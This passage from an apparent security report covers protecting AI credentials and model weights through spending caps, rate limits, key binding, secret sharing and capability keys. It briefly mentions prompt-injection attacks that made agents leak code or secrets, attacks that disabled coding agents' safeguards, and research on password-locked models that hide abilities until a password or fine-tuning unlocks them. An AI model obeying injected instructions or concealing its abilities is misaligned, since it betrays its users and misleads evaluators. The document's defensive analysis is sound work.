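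Nobody has shown how much money thieves made from the flaw. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* repeats developers' claims of unexpected Gemini bills, including one for $1 million and one for $10,000, and mentions the $82,000 theft from the Mexican company. These are the victims' own accounts, and none establishes that the stolen key came from a web page with an old map on it.

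The owners of these keys had followed Google's instructions, so a check when the keys were published would have found nothing wrong. They would have had to check again when somebody enabled Gemini, perhaps years later and on another team. It is safer to list the services each key may use, so that enabling a new service doesn't affect old keys. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* also recommends creating each key in a project used for nothing else.

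### How a spending cap limits the loss

A cap limits the bill however long a stolen credential works. Suppose an account has a monthly cap of C dollars and has already spent S dollars when the theft begins. If the provider takes δ hours to block requests after spending reaches the cap, and the thief spends r dollars an hour, then:

maximum loss that month = (C − S) + r × δ

The formula doesn't include the credential's lifetime. If the Mexican company had set a $500 cap and spent $100 of it before the theft, the thief could have spent at most $400 before reaching the cap. At $1,700 an hour, a ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap would have added about $280, for a total loss of about $680 instead of more than $82,000.

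Google introduced a cap of this kind the following month, with monthly limits for individual Gemini projects (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Enforcement lags by about ten minutes, and customers must pay for whatever they use in that time. At the rate estimated for the theft that supplied Jet Night, ten minutes of use would cost about $20,800.

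Monthly caps also reset, so a thief who starts on the last day of a month can spend up to the cap that day and again the next. Daily caps limit the loss more tightly. A thief could spend all of a $3,000 monthly cap in a single day, while a $100 daily cap would limit a 24-hour theft to $200, because the theft could fall on two calendar days. Anthropic documents a gateway for its Claude apps that can enforce daily, weekly and monthly caps for each developer.

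### Which providers actually stop requests

Some controls that providers describe as budgets or limits only send a warning. The main providers differ in which kind they offer:

| Provider | What can stop requests | Delay | When access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Optional monthly limit on an organisation or project | Short; a little extra use may get through | Next month, or when the owner raises or removes the limit |
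| Anthropic | Automatic monthly cap on most accounts; optional lower limits | None stated | Next month, or when the account gets a higher limit |
| Google (Gemini API) | Automatic cap on a billing account; optional monthly cap on a project | About ten minutes for the project cap | Next month, or when the owner lifts the project cap |
| Mistral AI | Optional monthly limit on a workspace | None stated | Next billing period, or when the owner raises the limit |
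| AWS (budgets for Bedrock) | An automatic action that the customer adds to a budget alert | Budget data usually updates every 8 to 12 hours | Depends on the action |

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a limit blocks requests only if the owner chooses to enforce it; otherwise, the account sends alerts and requests continue. OpenAI has changed this feature more than once. Willison (2024) welcomed a new project cap that rejected requests once spending reached it. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of project budgets that let requests continue after the limit. According to Torii, a software vendor, OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Owners therefore need to recheck old spending limits as well as old permissions.

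Anthropic automatically caps monthly spending for customers on its standard plans, at $500 on the lowest plan, $1,000 on the next and $200,000 on the highest. Customers with individually arranged limits have no automatic monthly cap. The $200,000 cap offers little protection to a company that normally spends $5,000 a month. A thief spending at the rate in METR's case would take about a week to reach it.

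Customers can set lower limits for the whole organisation or for one workspace. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, such as requests from the web console. The organisation's limit does cover that usage.

Google's caps may not always work as customers expect. In a post on Google's developer forum, *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer claims that charges reached €1,006.55 in May 2026 despite a €600 limit. Nobody appears to have verified this. A ten-minute delay could explain the extra €407 only if charges built up at about €2,400 an hour. That is faster than in the Mexican case but much slower than in the fastest reported thefts.

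AWS budgets react much more slowly because AWS updates budget information only up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. At $1,700 an hour, a thief could spend $13,600 to $20,400 between updates. The theft that supplied Jet Night could have finished before the first alert.

A budget alert also doesn't stop spending by itself, so a customer who wants a hard limit must connect it to an action that blocks access. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that customers can build to block individual users. One version uses exact billing data, has a delay of about an hour and costs about $3.50 a month to run. Another estimates spending from usage logs in nearly real time and costs about $15.50 a month. In August 2026, AWS (2026) extended its automatic detection of unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, including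 Claude, but this too sends alerts rather than blocking access.

### Rate limits

Rate limits can restrict how much text an account sends as well as how many requests it makes. They work within seconds, so they can stop a burst that would be over before a spending cap took effect. In CrowdStrike's case, the provider's rate limit ended the two-minute burst, whereas a spending cap with a ten-minute delay would not have blocked any of it.

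Providers set their standard limits high enough for busy customers, which also lets thieves make many requests. Jet Night's supplier averaged just over 1,000 requests a minute. Anthropic's standard limits for its newest models start at 4,000 requests a minute, so a limit that high would not have stopped the theft, though a separate limit on the amount of text might have slowed it.

Owners can do better by basing the limit on their own traffic. If the retailer's chatbot never receives more than 40 questions a minute, a limit of 60 leaves some room for a busy day. At ten cents a request, a thief could then run up at most $360 an hour in charges.

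Anthropic also limits how quickly an account's use of a model can grow. Each minute, the account can use up to its recent peak plus a fixed step, but never more than its normal rate limit. A thief who takes over an account with little recent use therefore can't immediately reach that rate limit. This would help less on an account like METR's, where large evaluations had already produced high peaks.

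### When a thief uses up the cap

A spending cap limits the bill from a stolen credential, but reaching the cap causes an outage. If the retailer sets a monthly cap of $1,000 and a thief spends $1,700 an hour, the chatbot will stop answering customers within about 35 minutes. If this happens on the second of the month and nobody raises the cap, the chatbot stays offline for about four weeks. The thief doesn't have to be after money, and could be a competitor or a bored teenager.

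If the retailer raises the cap while the stolen key still works, the thief can spend the new allowance too. On Google Cloud, when an owner manually lifts a cap that Google has enforced, it doesn't trigger again that month unless the owner also increases its amount, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. An owner who lifts the cap without revoking the stolen key may therefore have no limit on the thief's spending for the rest of the month.

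Separate caps for each project can keep the outage small. If the retailer's developers use one project for experiments and another for the chatbot, a thief who steals a key to the experimental project can exhaust only that project's cap. Separate caps don't help if the organisation's overall cap is so low that one project can use it up. The key must also lack permission to change billing settings, since some thieves in Unit 42's cases removed the victims' limits.

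Caps do little to protect secrets, because reading a confidential file or trying an unreleased model may cost less than any practical cap.

### Binding a credential to one caller

Engineers can bind an access token to a private key that stays with the legitimate caller. The caller must then prove that it has the key whenever it uses the token, so someone who copies only the token can't use it.

One method is DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", which the internet standard RFC 9449 defines. If the retailer's chatbot used it:

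1. The chatbot's server would create a private key and a matching public key.
2. When the server requested an access token, it would sign a short message with the private key. The issuing service would then link the token to the public key.
3. For each request to the model, the server would sign a new message containing the time, a unique identifier, the web address of the request and a fingerprint of the token.
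4. The provider would check that the signature matched the public key linked to the token, and that the message was recent and meant for that address.

A thief who found the access token in a log would fail at step 4. A copied signature would not help for long either, because each one is valid for only one request and soon expires.

The other main method is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the caller presents one too and proves once per connection that it has the matching private key. Under RFC 8705, the issuing service can link an access token to that certificate, so the token works only over connections that the certificate's holder opened.

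Neither method helps if the private key is in an ordinary file next to the token, where a thief can copy both. Keeping the key in secure hardware is safer because the hardware signs messages without releasing the key.

Binding is still uncommon in software for AI agents. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, of which 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on permanent API keys or similar tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, the family of login standards that includes DPoP, and OAuth issues bearer tokens by default.

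### A proposed authenticator for AI agents

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, combines keys stored in hardware with narrow scopes and short-lived tokens. He models it on passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a private key on their phone or computer instead of a password. A passkey normally needs a person to approve each login, so an agent that works alone can't use one.

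In his design, a separate program called the authenticator holds a different private key for each service the agent uses. A person first approves a "mandate" by signing it with their passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when its permission ends.

When the agent needs to use a service, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement about the requested action. The software that runs the agent adds the service's address, taken from the actual network connection. Malicious instructions in a web page may therefore cause the agent to contact an attacker's server, but they can't make it produce a login that works on any other service. If the login is valid, the service returns a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

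The mandate can also require a person to approve certain actions individually, such as publishing software. The authenticator sends a description of the action to the person's phone, and the approval covers only that action. An agent may pass some of its permissions to another agent if the mandate allows it, but the second agent can't receive more permissions than the first has. Enabling a new service wouldn't add permissions to an existing mandate, whereas enabling Gemini gave existing Google Maps keys access to it.

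Ganesan has not measured how well this works. He instead considered five real incidents from 2025 and 2026 and judged what his design would have done:

| Incident | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions made an agent publish private code from GitHub | Contained | The mandate would limit the agent to named repositories |
| Hidden instructions made several coding agents reveal secrets | Blocked | The agents would have no secrets to reveal |
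| Several attacks disabled coding agents' safeguards | Contained | The authenticator enforces its rules outside the agent |
| Malicious software took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Blocked | The hardware would not release its keys |
| The Shai-Hulud worm stole credentials and used them to publish copies of itself | Blocked | A person would have to approve each publication |

These judgments seem reasonable for an ideal version of the design, but a real one would probably do worse. The fourth result depends on every service on the machine accepting the new kind of key. Ganesan's design lets the authenticator obtain ordinary tokens for services that don't, and other programs on the same machine might still keep permanent keys on its disk. The last result depends on people reading approval requests carefully, and Ganesan acknowledges that they may get so used to these requests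 that they approve them without thinking.

### What binding can and cannot stop

Binding a credential to a device works best against an attacker who copies the credential once. If METR's researcher had used a key stored in secure hardware, the attacker could not have used it from another machine.

An intruder who stays on the machine doesn't need a copy of the key, because the hardware can sign the intruder's requests too. Ganesan's authenticator checks which program is making the request, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat this check.

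An intruder could also sign messages dated in the future and use them after leaving the victim's machine. RFC 9449 lets a server prevent this by requiring each message to include a random value that the server has just issued. The intruder then has to keep working through the machine, and loses access when the owner disconnects it.

Authorised users who want to share their access can get around binding by relaying requests. They run a gateway on their own computer that accepts other people's requests, signs them with the computer's hardware-held key and returns the provider's answers. The provider receives valid proof from the right device with each request. Requiring the user's approval doesn't help, because the user is willing to give it.

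Relaying is less convenient than handing over a key. The user has to keep the gateway running, and everyone else loses access when it stops. Everyone's requests also count against that user's limits. If an employer allows each person $20 of use a day, a user who shares with nine friends leaves the ten of them an average of $2 each. That may discourage people from sharing access to save their friends money, but an outsider who wants a few answers from a restricted model needs very little of the allowance.

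## Splitting a key into shares

Binding keeps a private key inside one device, but an intruder who controls that device can still use the key. An owner can avoid depending on a single device or person by splitting the key among several holders so that none of them can use it alone.

### Why cutting a key in half is weak

The simplest way to split a key is to cut it in two and give each half to a different person, but a thief who steals one half has much less left to guess. Suppose a company encrypts its model weights with a 128-bit key, a random string of 128 ones and zeros. There are about 340 trillion trillion trillion such strings, far too many to try. A thief with one half has only 64 bits left to guess, and a machine that tested a trillion guesses a second would need at most seven months. If the company had cut the key into three pieces and the thief had stolen two, the same machine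 would need at most nine seconds.

Guessing the rest of an API key is harder, because the thief has to send each guess to the provider. But cutting the key in half still means that nobody can use it if either person loses their half.

### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solved both problems. It starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. In Shamir's scheme, each scientist holds a single number no longer than the secret.

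The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. To split a secret so that any two holders can recover it, the owner draws a line that starts at the secret and has a random slope, then gives each holder a different point on the line. For a threshold of three, the owner uses a curve that three points determine. In general, a t-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree t − 1.

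Shamir's arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means that results wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 96 + 1 is 0 and 108 is 11. Suppose the secret is 42, the prime is 97 and the random slope is 17. The line is:

f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

The three holders receive f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

Any two holders can now recover the key. From share one to share three, the line rises by 93 − 59 = 34 in two steps, or 17 per step, so going back one step from 59 gives the key, 42. A computer would instead multiply each share by a fixed weight and add the results. For shares one and three, the weights are 50 and 48, and 50 × 59 + 48 × 93 = 7,414, which is 42 modulo 97.

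A thief who steals only share one learns that the line passes through 59 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 59, and a secret of 60 would require a slope of 96, because 60 + 96 wraps around to 59. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all 97 remain equally likely, no matter how fast the thief's computer is.

With a prime this small, the thief could try all 97 possible secrets. Real systems either use a prime larger than any possible key or split a long key into blocks. A thief who steals one share of a 128-bit key must still guess all 128 bits.

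The basic scheme does not detect a wrong share. If the third holder submitted 90 instead of 93, the calculation would give 92 instead of 42, without showing which holder was at fault. Later schemes, known as verifiable secret sharing, publish extra values that let each holder check a share without seeing the others.

Shamir also showed how to give some people more authority by giving them more shares. In a scheme with a threshold of three, a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each remaining executive one. The president could then rebuild the key alone, but so could a thief who broke into the president's computer.

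### An API key must be whole when a program sends it

Splitting an ordinary API key protects it only in storage. The provider expects the complete key with every request, so somebody has to reassemble it before the software can use it.

Shamir's own example has the same weakness. He imagined a company that signs its cheques electronically and gives each executive a card with one share. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir points out that the machine holds no secret between uses, so nobody needs to protect it from inspection. But someone who secretly altered the machine could copy the key during the next signing.

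Splitting the key would therefore do little to protect the retailer's chatbot, which sends the key with every question. The server would have to keep the rebuilt key in memory or rebuild it from the shares for each question, and an intruder on the server could copy it either way.

Splitting a key suits keys that people rarely use. If a company needs its OpenAI Admin key twice a year, three managers could each keep a share, and any two could meet to rebuild the key on a clean computer. Afterwards they could revoke that key, create a new one and split the new one, so that any copy of the old key left on the computer would no longer work.

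### Signing without rebuilding the key

Some keys, such as the private keys that sign identity tokens, never leave their owner's computers. If such a key is split, the holders of its shares can each do part of the calculation and combine the results. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* explains that the shares stay separate even during the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct the key. NIST is collecting reference designs and may later issue recommendations.

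Suppose the retailer runs its own identity system, which signs the identity tokens that the chatbot exchanges for access to a model. A thief who copied the signing key could issue such tokens at will. To prevent this, the retailer splits the key 2-of-3 among three servers and uses FROST, a signing method specified in RFC 9591 by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. To sign a token:

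1. A program called the coordinator chooses two servers, say one and three.
2. Each server generates two secret random numbers and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it.
3. The coordinator sends both servers the token and all the commitments.
4. Each server checks that it should sign this token, calculates its part of the signature and deletes its random numbers.
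5. The coordinator adds the two parts together and checks the result with the public key.

The small example from Shamir's scheme shows why this works. Suppose the secret key is 42 and the token and commitments produce the number 3, called the challenge. Server one multiplies its share, 59, by its weight, 50, and by the challenge, which gives 23 modulo 97. It hides this result by adding a random number, say 33, and sends the sum, 56. Server three does the same with its share of 93, weight of 48 and random number of 60, and sends 66.

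The coordinator adds 56 and 66 and gets 25 modulo 97. A single signer with the whole key and a random number of 93 (the sum of 33 and 60) would get the same answer, because 93 + 3 × 42 is also 25 modulo 97. The coordinator now has a valid signature without having seen the key or any share. Unlike this example, FROST uses far larger numbers and combines each server's two random numbers in a way that blocks a forgery attack on earlier methods.

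The finished signature looks as if one signer had made it. One version of FROST produces signatures that existing software for Ed25519, a common signature system, can verify. If the model provider accepted Ed25519 signatures, it would not need to know that the retailer had split its key. No AI provider or customer appears to have described this arrangement publicly.

FROST prevents forgery even if an attacker controls the coordinator and one of the three servers. But if the servers sign whatever they receive, an intruder on the coordinator could request a token in the chatbot's name and get a valid signature without stealing any share. Connolly and colleagues therefore recommend that signers check each message. Each of the retailer's servers could independently confirm that the chatbot had requested the token and that the token's lifetime was within the retailer's limit.

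The method has other weak points:

- **Creating the key:** the simplest way is for one computer, the dealer, to generate the key and hand out the shares. That computer has the whole key until it deletes it. The servers can avoid this by generating the key jointly.
- **Reusing random numbers:** if a server uses the same random numbers for two signatures, an attacker may be able to calculate its secret. A server restored from an old backup must therefore not continue a signing that it had already started.
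- **Uncooperative signers:** once signing has begun, either chosen server can spoil it by sending a wrong part or none. The coordinator can identify a wrong part and try again with another server.

FROST also needs two rounds of messages, which adds some delay to each signature.

### A server that can refuse

An organisation can also split a key between a user and a server that the organisation controls. *A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities* (Boneh, Ding and colleagues, 2001) describes such a system for companies that need to cut off an employee immediately. The employee can't sign a message or decrypt an email without the server, called a security mediator, so the company can revoke both abilities by setting the server to reject that employee's requests.

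Their system uses RSA, which signs a message by raising it to a secret power, d, modulo a number, n. A trusted computer splits d into two parts that add up to d and gives one to the employee and the other to the server. Each raises the message to the power of its own part, and multiplying the two results modulo n gives the ordinary signature.

Suppose n is 33 and d is 7, though real numbers would be far larger. Exponents in this example wrap around at 20, so d could be split into 12 for the employee and 15 for the server, which add up to 27 and wrap around to 7. To sign the message 2, the employee calculates 2¹², which is 4 modulo 33, and the server calculates 2¹⁵, which is 32 modulo 33. Multiplying these results gives 128, which is 29 modulo 33. Someone with the whole key would get the same signature, since 2⁷ is also 128.

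Ordinary revocation works only if everyone who receives a signature checks whether its key is still valid. Some systems, such as OpenAI's token exchange, don't check. With a security mediator they don't need to, because a revoked employee can't make new signatures. But old signatures remain valid, and an access token the employee has already obtained with one may keep working until it expires.

A thief who breaks into the server can restore access for revoked employees or prevent future revocations, but still can't sign for an employee without that employee's part of the key. Boneh and colleagues suggest splitting the server's part among several servers to make such a break-in harder.

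In their first version, a central computer created each employee's key and so had the whole key. They presented this as useful for a company that might need a former employee's files, and noted that the employee and server could instead create the key jointly. Joint creation is better for limiting leaks, because a break-in at the central computer could expose everyone's keys.

SplitKey, a system of this kind made by the Estonian company Cybernetica, underlies Smart-ID, a login and signature service in the Baltic states. The user's phone holds one part of the key, and Cybernetica's system uses another part on a server. Laud, Pankova and colleagues (2026), in *SplitKey*, put the number of active users at 3.7 million in a region of 6.1 million people.

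SplitKey also protects the phone's part of the key with a PIN. Someone who copied an ordinary file encrypted with a four-digit PIN could try every combination in a fraction of a second. Laud and colleagues designed the phone's data so that a thief can't tell whether a guess is correct without contacting the server, which can count the failures. The server also gives the phone a code that lets the server eventually detect if two devices are using copies of the same key. These claims come from the developers, although they have also published security proofs.

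For AI access, this has the same limits as binding a key to a device. It would stop a thief who copies data from a laptop once, but not an intruder who stays on the laptop or a user who relays other people's requests. But the organisation could cut off either of them quickly once it noticed.

### Renewing the shares

A patient attacker might steal one share this year and another next year. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) showed how to make old shares useless without changing the secret. The holders regularly replace their shares with new ones from a different line through the same starting point.

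In the earlier example, they could add 5x to the line:

f(x) = 42 + 22x (mod 97)

The secret is still 42, because 5x is zero when x is zero. The new shares are 64, 86 and 11. A thief who stole share one before the change and share two after it would have 59 and 86. The line through those two points rises by 27 a step, so the thief would calculate the secret as 59 − 27 = 32 instead of 42.

No one has to rebuild the key to do this, and no single holder chooses the 5. Each holder picks a random line through zero and privately sends every other holder the line's value at the recipient's position. Suppose the three holders choose slopes of 30, 51 and 21, which add up to 102, or 5 modulo 97. Holder one then adds 5 to its share, holder two adds 10 and holder three adds 15.

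Everyone must then erase their old shares, because a thief who found shares one and two in last month's backups could still combine 59 and 76 to get 42. Renewal is also the safest way to remove a holder, because a former employee may have kept a copy of their share. The remaining holders can renew their shares without including that person.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If the holders renew their shares every week, an attacker has one week instead of five years to steal enough of them. The method works only if attackers control fewer than half the holders in any period. A holder that an attacker controls during the renewal itself counts toward that limit in both the old period and the new one. The holders can also repair a lost or damaged share without revealing it to anyone else.

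Renewing the shares does nothing if the whole key has already leaked, so the owner of an API key should just replace it. Renewal is more useful for a key that is hard to replace, such as one that decrypts many stored copies of a model.

### The trade-off between leaks and availability

A higher threshold makes a key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose that, independently of the others, each holder has a 5 per cent chance of leaking their share in a year and is available 99 per cent of the time.

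In a 2-of-3 scheme, a thief needs at least two shares. With p for the chance that one share leaks, the chance that the key leaks is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

The same formula gives the chance that at least two holders are available:

3 × 0.99² × 0.01 + 0.99³ = 99.97%

The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Share of the time that the key is usable |
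|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 99% |
| Three holders, each with the whole key | 14.3% | 99.9999% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 98.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 99.97% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 97.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 99.999% |

Copying the whole key to three people almost guarantees that someone can use it but nearly triples the risk of a leak. A 2-of-3 scheme is less likely to leak than a key with a single holder, and the key is more often usable. A 3-of-3 scheme leaks even less often, but its key would be unusable for about 11 days a year, compared with less than three hours for 2-of-3. If any holder in a 3-of-3 scheme lost their share permanently, nobody could use the key again.

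A 3-of-5 split does better than 2-of-3 in both columns, but the owner has to find five suitable people or protect five servers. Both splits follow Shamir's recommendation for storing keys, which is to set a threshold of k among 2k − 1 holders so that the key survives the loss of k − 1 shares and remains secret after the theft of k − 1.

Renewal further lowers the risks in the first column. If the 5 per cent annual risk is spread evenly over the year and each thief copies a share only once, weekly renewal reduces the 2-of-3 risk from 0.725 per cent to about 0.015 per cent, because the thief would have to obtain two shares in the same week.

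### When shares leak together

These figures are too optimistic if one mistake can expose several shares. If three servers run the same software, a flaw in it would let an intruder into all of them. One administrator may be able to log in to every server, or a single backup system may copy all their disks. In any of these cases, the thief may need only one break-in.

Suppose each share still has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, but one percentage point of that comes from a flaw in software that all the holders use. If an attacker exploits the flaw, all the shares leak. The risk in the 2-of-3 scheme doubles, from 0.725 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. In the 3-of-3 scheme, it rises from 0.0125 per cent to just over 1 per cent, about 80 times as high. Adding more holders who run the same software cannot reduce the risk below 1 per cent.

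To get the protection in the table, an owner therefore has to separate the holders in practice. Different people should administer the servers, which should ideally run different software and use different cloud companies. This takes more work, so a company may be tempted to put all three shares in one cloud account. That would still protect against someone who found a single lost disk or configuration file, but not against someone who stole the account administrator's password.

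The same applies to availability. If all three servers depend on one cloud region, an outage there stops all three, so the 2-of-3 scheme is no more reliable than the region.

### Two people to approve access to weights

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has publicly said that access to its model weights needs two people's approval. In May 2025, it began using a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

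A company can enforce a two-person rule without splitting a key. An engineer asks for access, a colleague approves, and the access system unlocks the weights. This is easier to run than a split key and leaves a record of who approved each request. But the access system can unlock the weights by itself, so an administrator who can change its rules may be able to bypass the second person. If the company instead split the decryption key between two people or two separately managed systems, no one with only one share could decrypt the weights. Anthropic's description does not make clear which method it uses.

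The number of people who can approve a request also matters. Suppose any two of 50 engineers can unlock the weights, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each engineer's account in a given year. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 9 per cent chance of getting at least two accounts that year. With only three engineers, the chance would be 0.03 per cent. A two-person rule with a large group of approvers can therefore be weaker than trusting one well-protected person.

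Approval also fails if the second person agrees to everything. Colleagues who approve 20 requests a day may stop reading them, as users of Ganesan's authenticator might. Approval works better if requests are rare and state which weights the requester needs, where the weights will go and for how long.

Anthropic also uses egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how much data can leave its network. At ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 28 hours to copy out, which might give staff time to notice two people misusing their access. An API key, by contrast, is short enough to send in a single message.

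### A split decryption key at EigenAI

The EigenAI service runs AI models for customers who want to check that the answers are genuine, for instance because an answer will settle a bet. The company running the model publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If someone disputes an answer, a group of verifiers decrypts the record, runs the model again and compares the results.

The verifiers need a decryption key, but a verifier who kept it could read customers' private requests. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, therefore split the key t-of-n among several key servers. These servers release their shares only to a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the computer's owner. When there is a dispute:

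1. A verifier starts the approved software in a trusted execution environment.
2. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software.
3. Each key server checks the statement and sends its share over an encrypted connection.
4. The software rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the record and runs the model.
5. The software erases the key.

This protects the key well between disputes, since a thief would have to break into several key servers. But the key is whole in step 4, so EigenAI's system is closer to Shamir's cheque machine than to FROST. Each verifier in the group rebuilds its own copy, which gives an attacker several places to try to steal one.

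All the key servers trust the same kind of signed statement, so an attacker who could forge one could get the key without breaking into any of them. An attacker who could read the isolated memory could do the same. One key decrypts the records of many customers, and those records stay available online. EigenAI changes the key periodically, and its key servers refuse to release shares of old keys, but someone who had already copied an old key could still read the records it decrypts.

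Alves and colleagues are describing a system they developed themselves, and they leave at least one detail unexplained. They state that the company running the model never sees customers' requests in readable form, but in their design that company runs the model and then encrypts the request and answer. Its computers would normally need the readable text to do this. Splitting the decryption key protects the published records but not the text at this earlier stage.

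### Separate secrets for the model's owner and its user

Two parties can also make a computation depend on both without sharing a key. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built such a system for a model's owner and a client who do not trust the cloud company between them. The owner has an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for a task, and the client has confidential text for the model to process.

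The owner stores the encrypted adapter in the cloud. Before a request, the owner and the client each check that the cloud server is running the approved software in an isolated environment, and that their encrypted connection ends inside that environment. The owner then sends the key for the adapter, and the client sends the text. If either is not satisfied, they can withhold the key or the text, and the specialised model can't process the client's text.

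Each party has a complete secret, so this is not a threshold scheme. If the owner's key leaks, the thief can decrypt a copy of the adapter without the client's help. The advantage is that the owner does not need to trust the client with the weights, and the client does not need to trust the owner with the text.

Li and colleagues tested the system on real hardware. When they altered the application or the settings used to start it, the checks failed before either party released its secret. In 400 test conversations, the full service produced exactly the same text as the model run directly inside the same isolated environment. In steady use, the service took about 1 per cent longer than the model run directly. That figure leaves out any slowdown from the isolated environment itself, because both versions ran inside it.

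During the tests, the cloud company's hardware reported that its security software was out of date. A strict policy would have blocked the release of the secrets, so the researchers wrote an exception to run the experiment. A business with a deadline might do the same, and both parties would then rely on hardware that may have known flaws.

### After someone has copied the weights or answers

Splitting a key controls who can unlock something, but it doesn't protect a copy that is already unlocked. If two engineers properly approve the decryption of a model's weights and an intruder copies the decrypted file, the intruder can run the model without any key. Renewing the shares or having a server refuse later decryption requests won't prevent this.

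Threshold decryption does not avoid this problem. The owner of a large file usually encrypts it with its own key, then encrypts that key with a public key. In the email system that Boneh and colleagues describe, the employee and the server jointly decrypt only the message's short key, which the employee's computer then uses to decrypt the message. If a company protected its weights the same way, its private key would never exist whole, but the machine running the model would still have both the file key and the decrypted weights.

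Answers from the model can leak too, because an authorised user can save them, forward them or use them to train another model. Li and colleagues don't analyse cases where a client reconstructs a model's abilities from its legitimate answers, because the system is meant to provide those answers. The model's owner can limit how much a client collects by refusing further requests, but can't recall answers the client already has.

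## Keys that unlock capabilities in published model weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the protections described so far. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, the developer can no longer monitor a downloaded copy, revoke access to it or update its safeguards.

Some developers may want to publish a model for everyone but reserve certain abilities, such as help with advanced virology, for approved users. They could keep the version with those abilities on a server, but a hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' records outside its network couldn't use it. A capability key would let the hospital unlock those abilities in the copy it already has.

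### Why passwords in the prompt failed

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They did this to find out whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities, not to propose a lock for published models.

The training data paired prompts containing the password with a strong model's answers, and all other prompts with a much weaker model's answers. In the programming test, a model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

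The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on new examples. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter contains less information for the model to learn from than a whole program. Fine-tuning on one locked ability could also unlock others, including those locked with different passwords.

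The lock was weak because the abilities were still in the weights. The model had only learned when to use them, and a little more training could change that.

### How a Tiered Language Model works

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) moved the key from the prompt into the weights. In their Tiered Language Models, the key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two neurons or two attention heads (components that relate the words in a text to one another) between different layers of the model. The swaps rearrange about 5 per cent of the model's parameters without changing their values.

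Anyone can run the weights as published, but an approved user who first applies the swaps gets a model with extra abilities. This works only if the developer plans for it from the start. Random swaps to 5 per cent of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary model not designed for them, cut its score on a broad knowledge test from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent.

The developer therefore trains the model in two stages:

1. **Joint pretraining:** the model learns from public text in both arrangements. The movable 5 per cent learns only from the keyed arrangement's errors, while the other 95 per cent learns equally from both. The public arrangement therefore comes to rely mainly on the 95 per cent.
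2. **Private fine-tuning:** the developer freezes the 95 per cent and trains the movable part on restricted material, using the keyed arrangement.

The second stage could still harm the public model, which contains the same movable parameters. To prevent this, the training minimises:

total loss = private loss + β × drift

The private loss measures the keyed model's errors on the restricted material. The drift measures how far the public model's predictions on ordinary text have moved since the first stage. In the main experiments, β was 0.1.

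El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. Both are tiny by current standards and have no dangerous abilities to lock, so the researchers used harmless substitutes. The larger model learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public arrangement's Spanish didn't improve and its English didn't get worse. In a separate test of following instructions, judged by another AI model, the keyed arrangement won more than 85 per cent of comparisons and the public one about 15 per cent. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, and only the keyed arrangement could recall them.

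A model can also have several keys for different levels of access. In one test, the first key unlocked German, the second added Turkish and the third added Spanish.

### Training cost and key size

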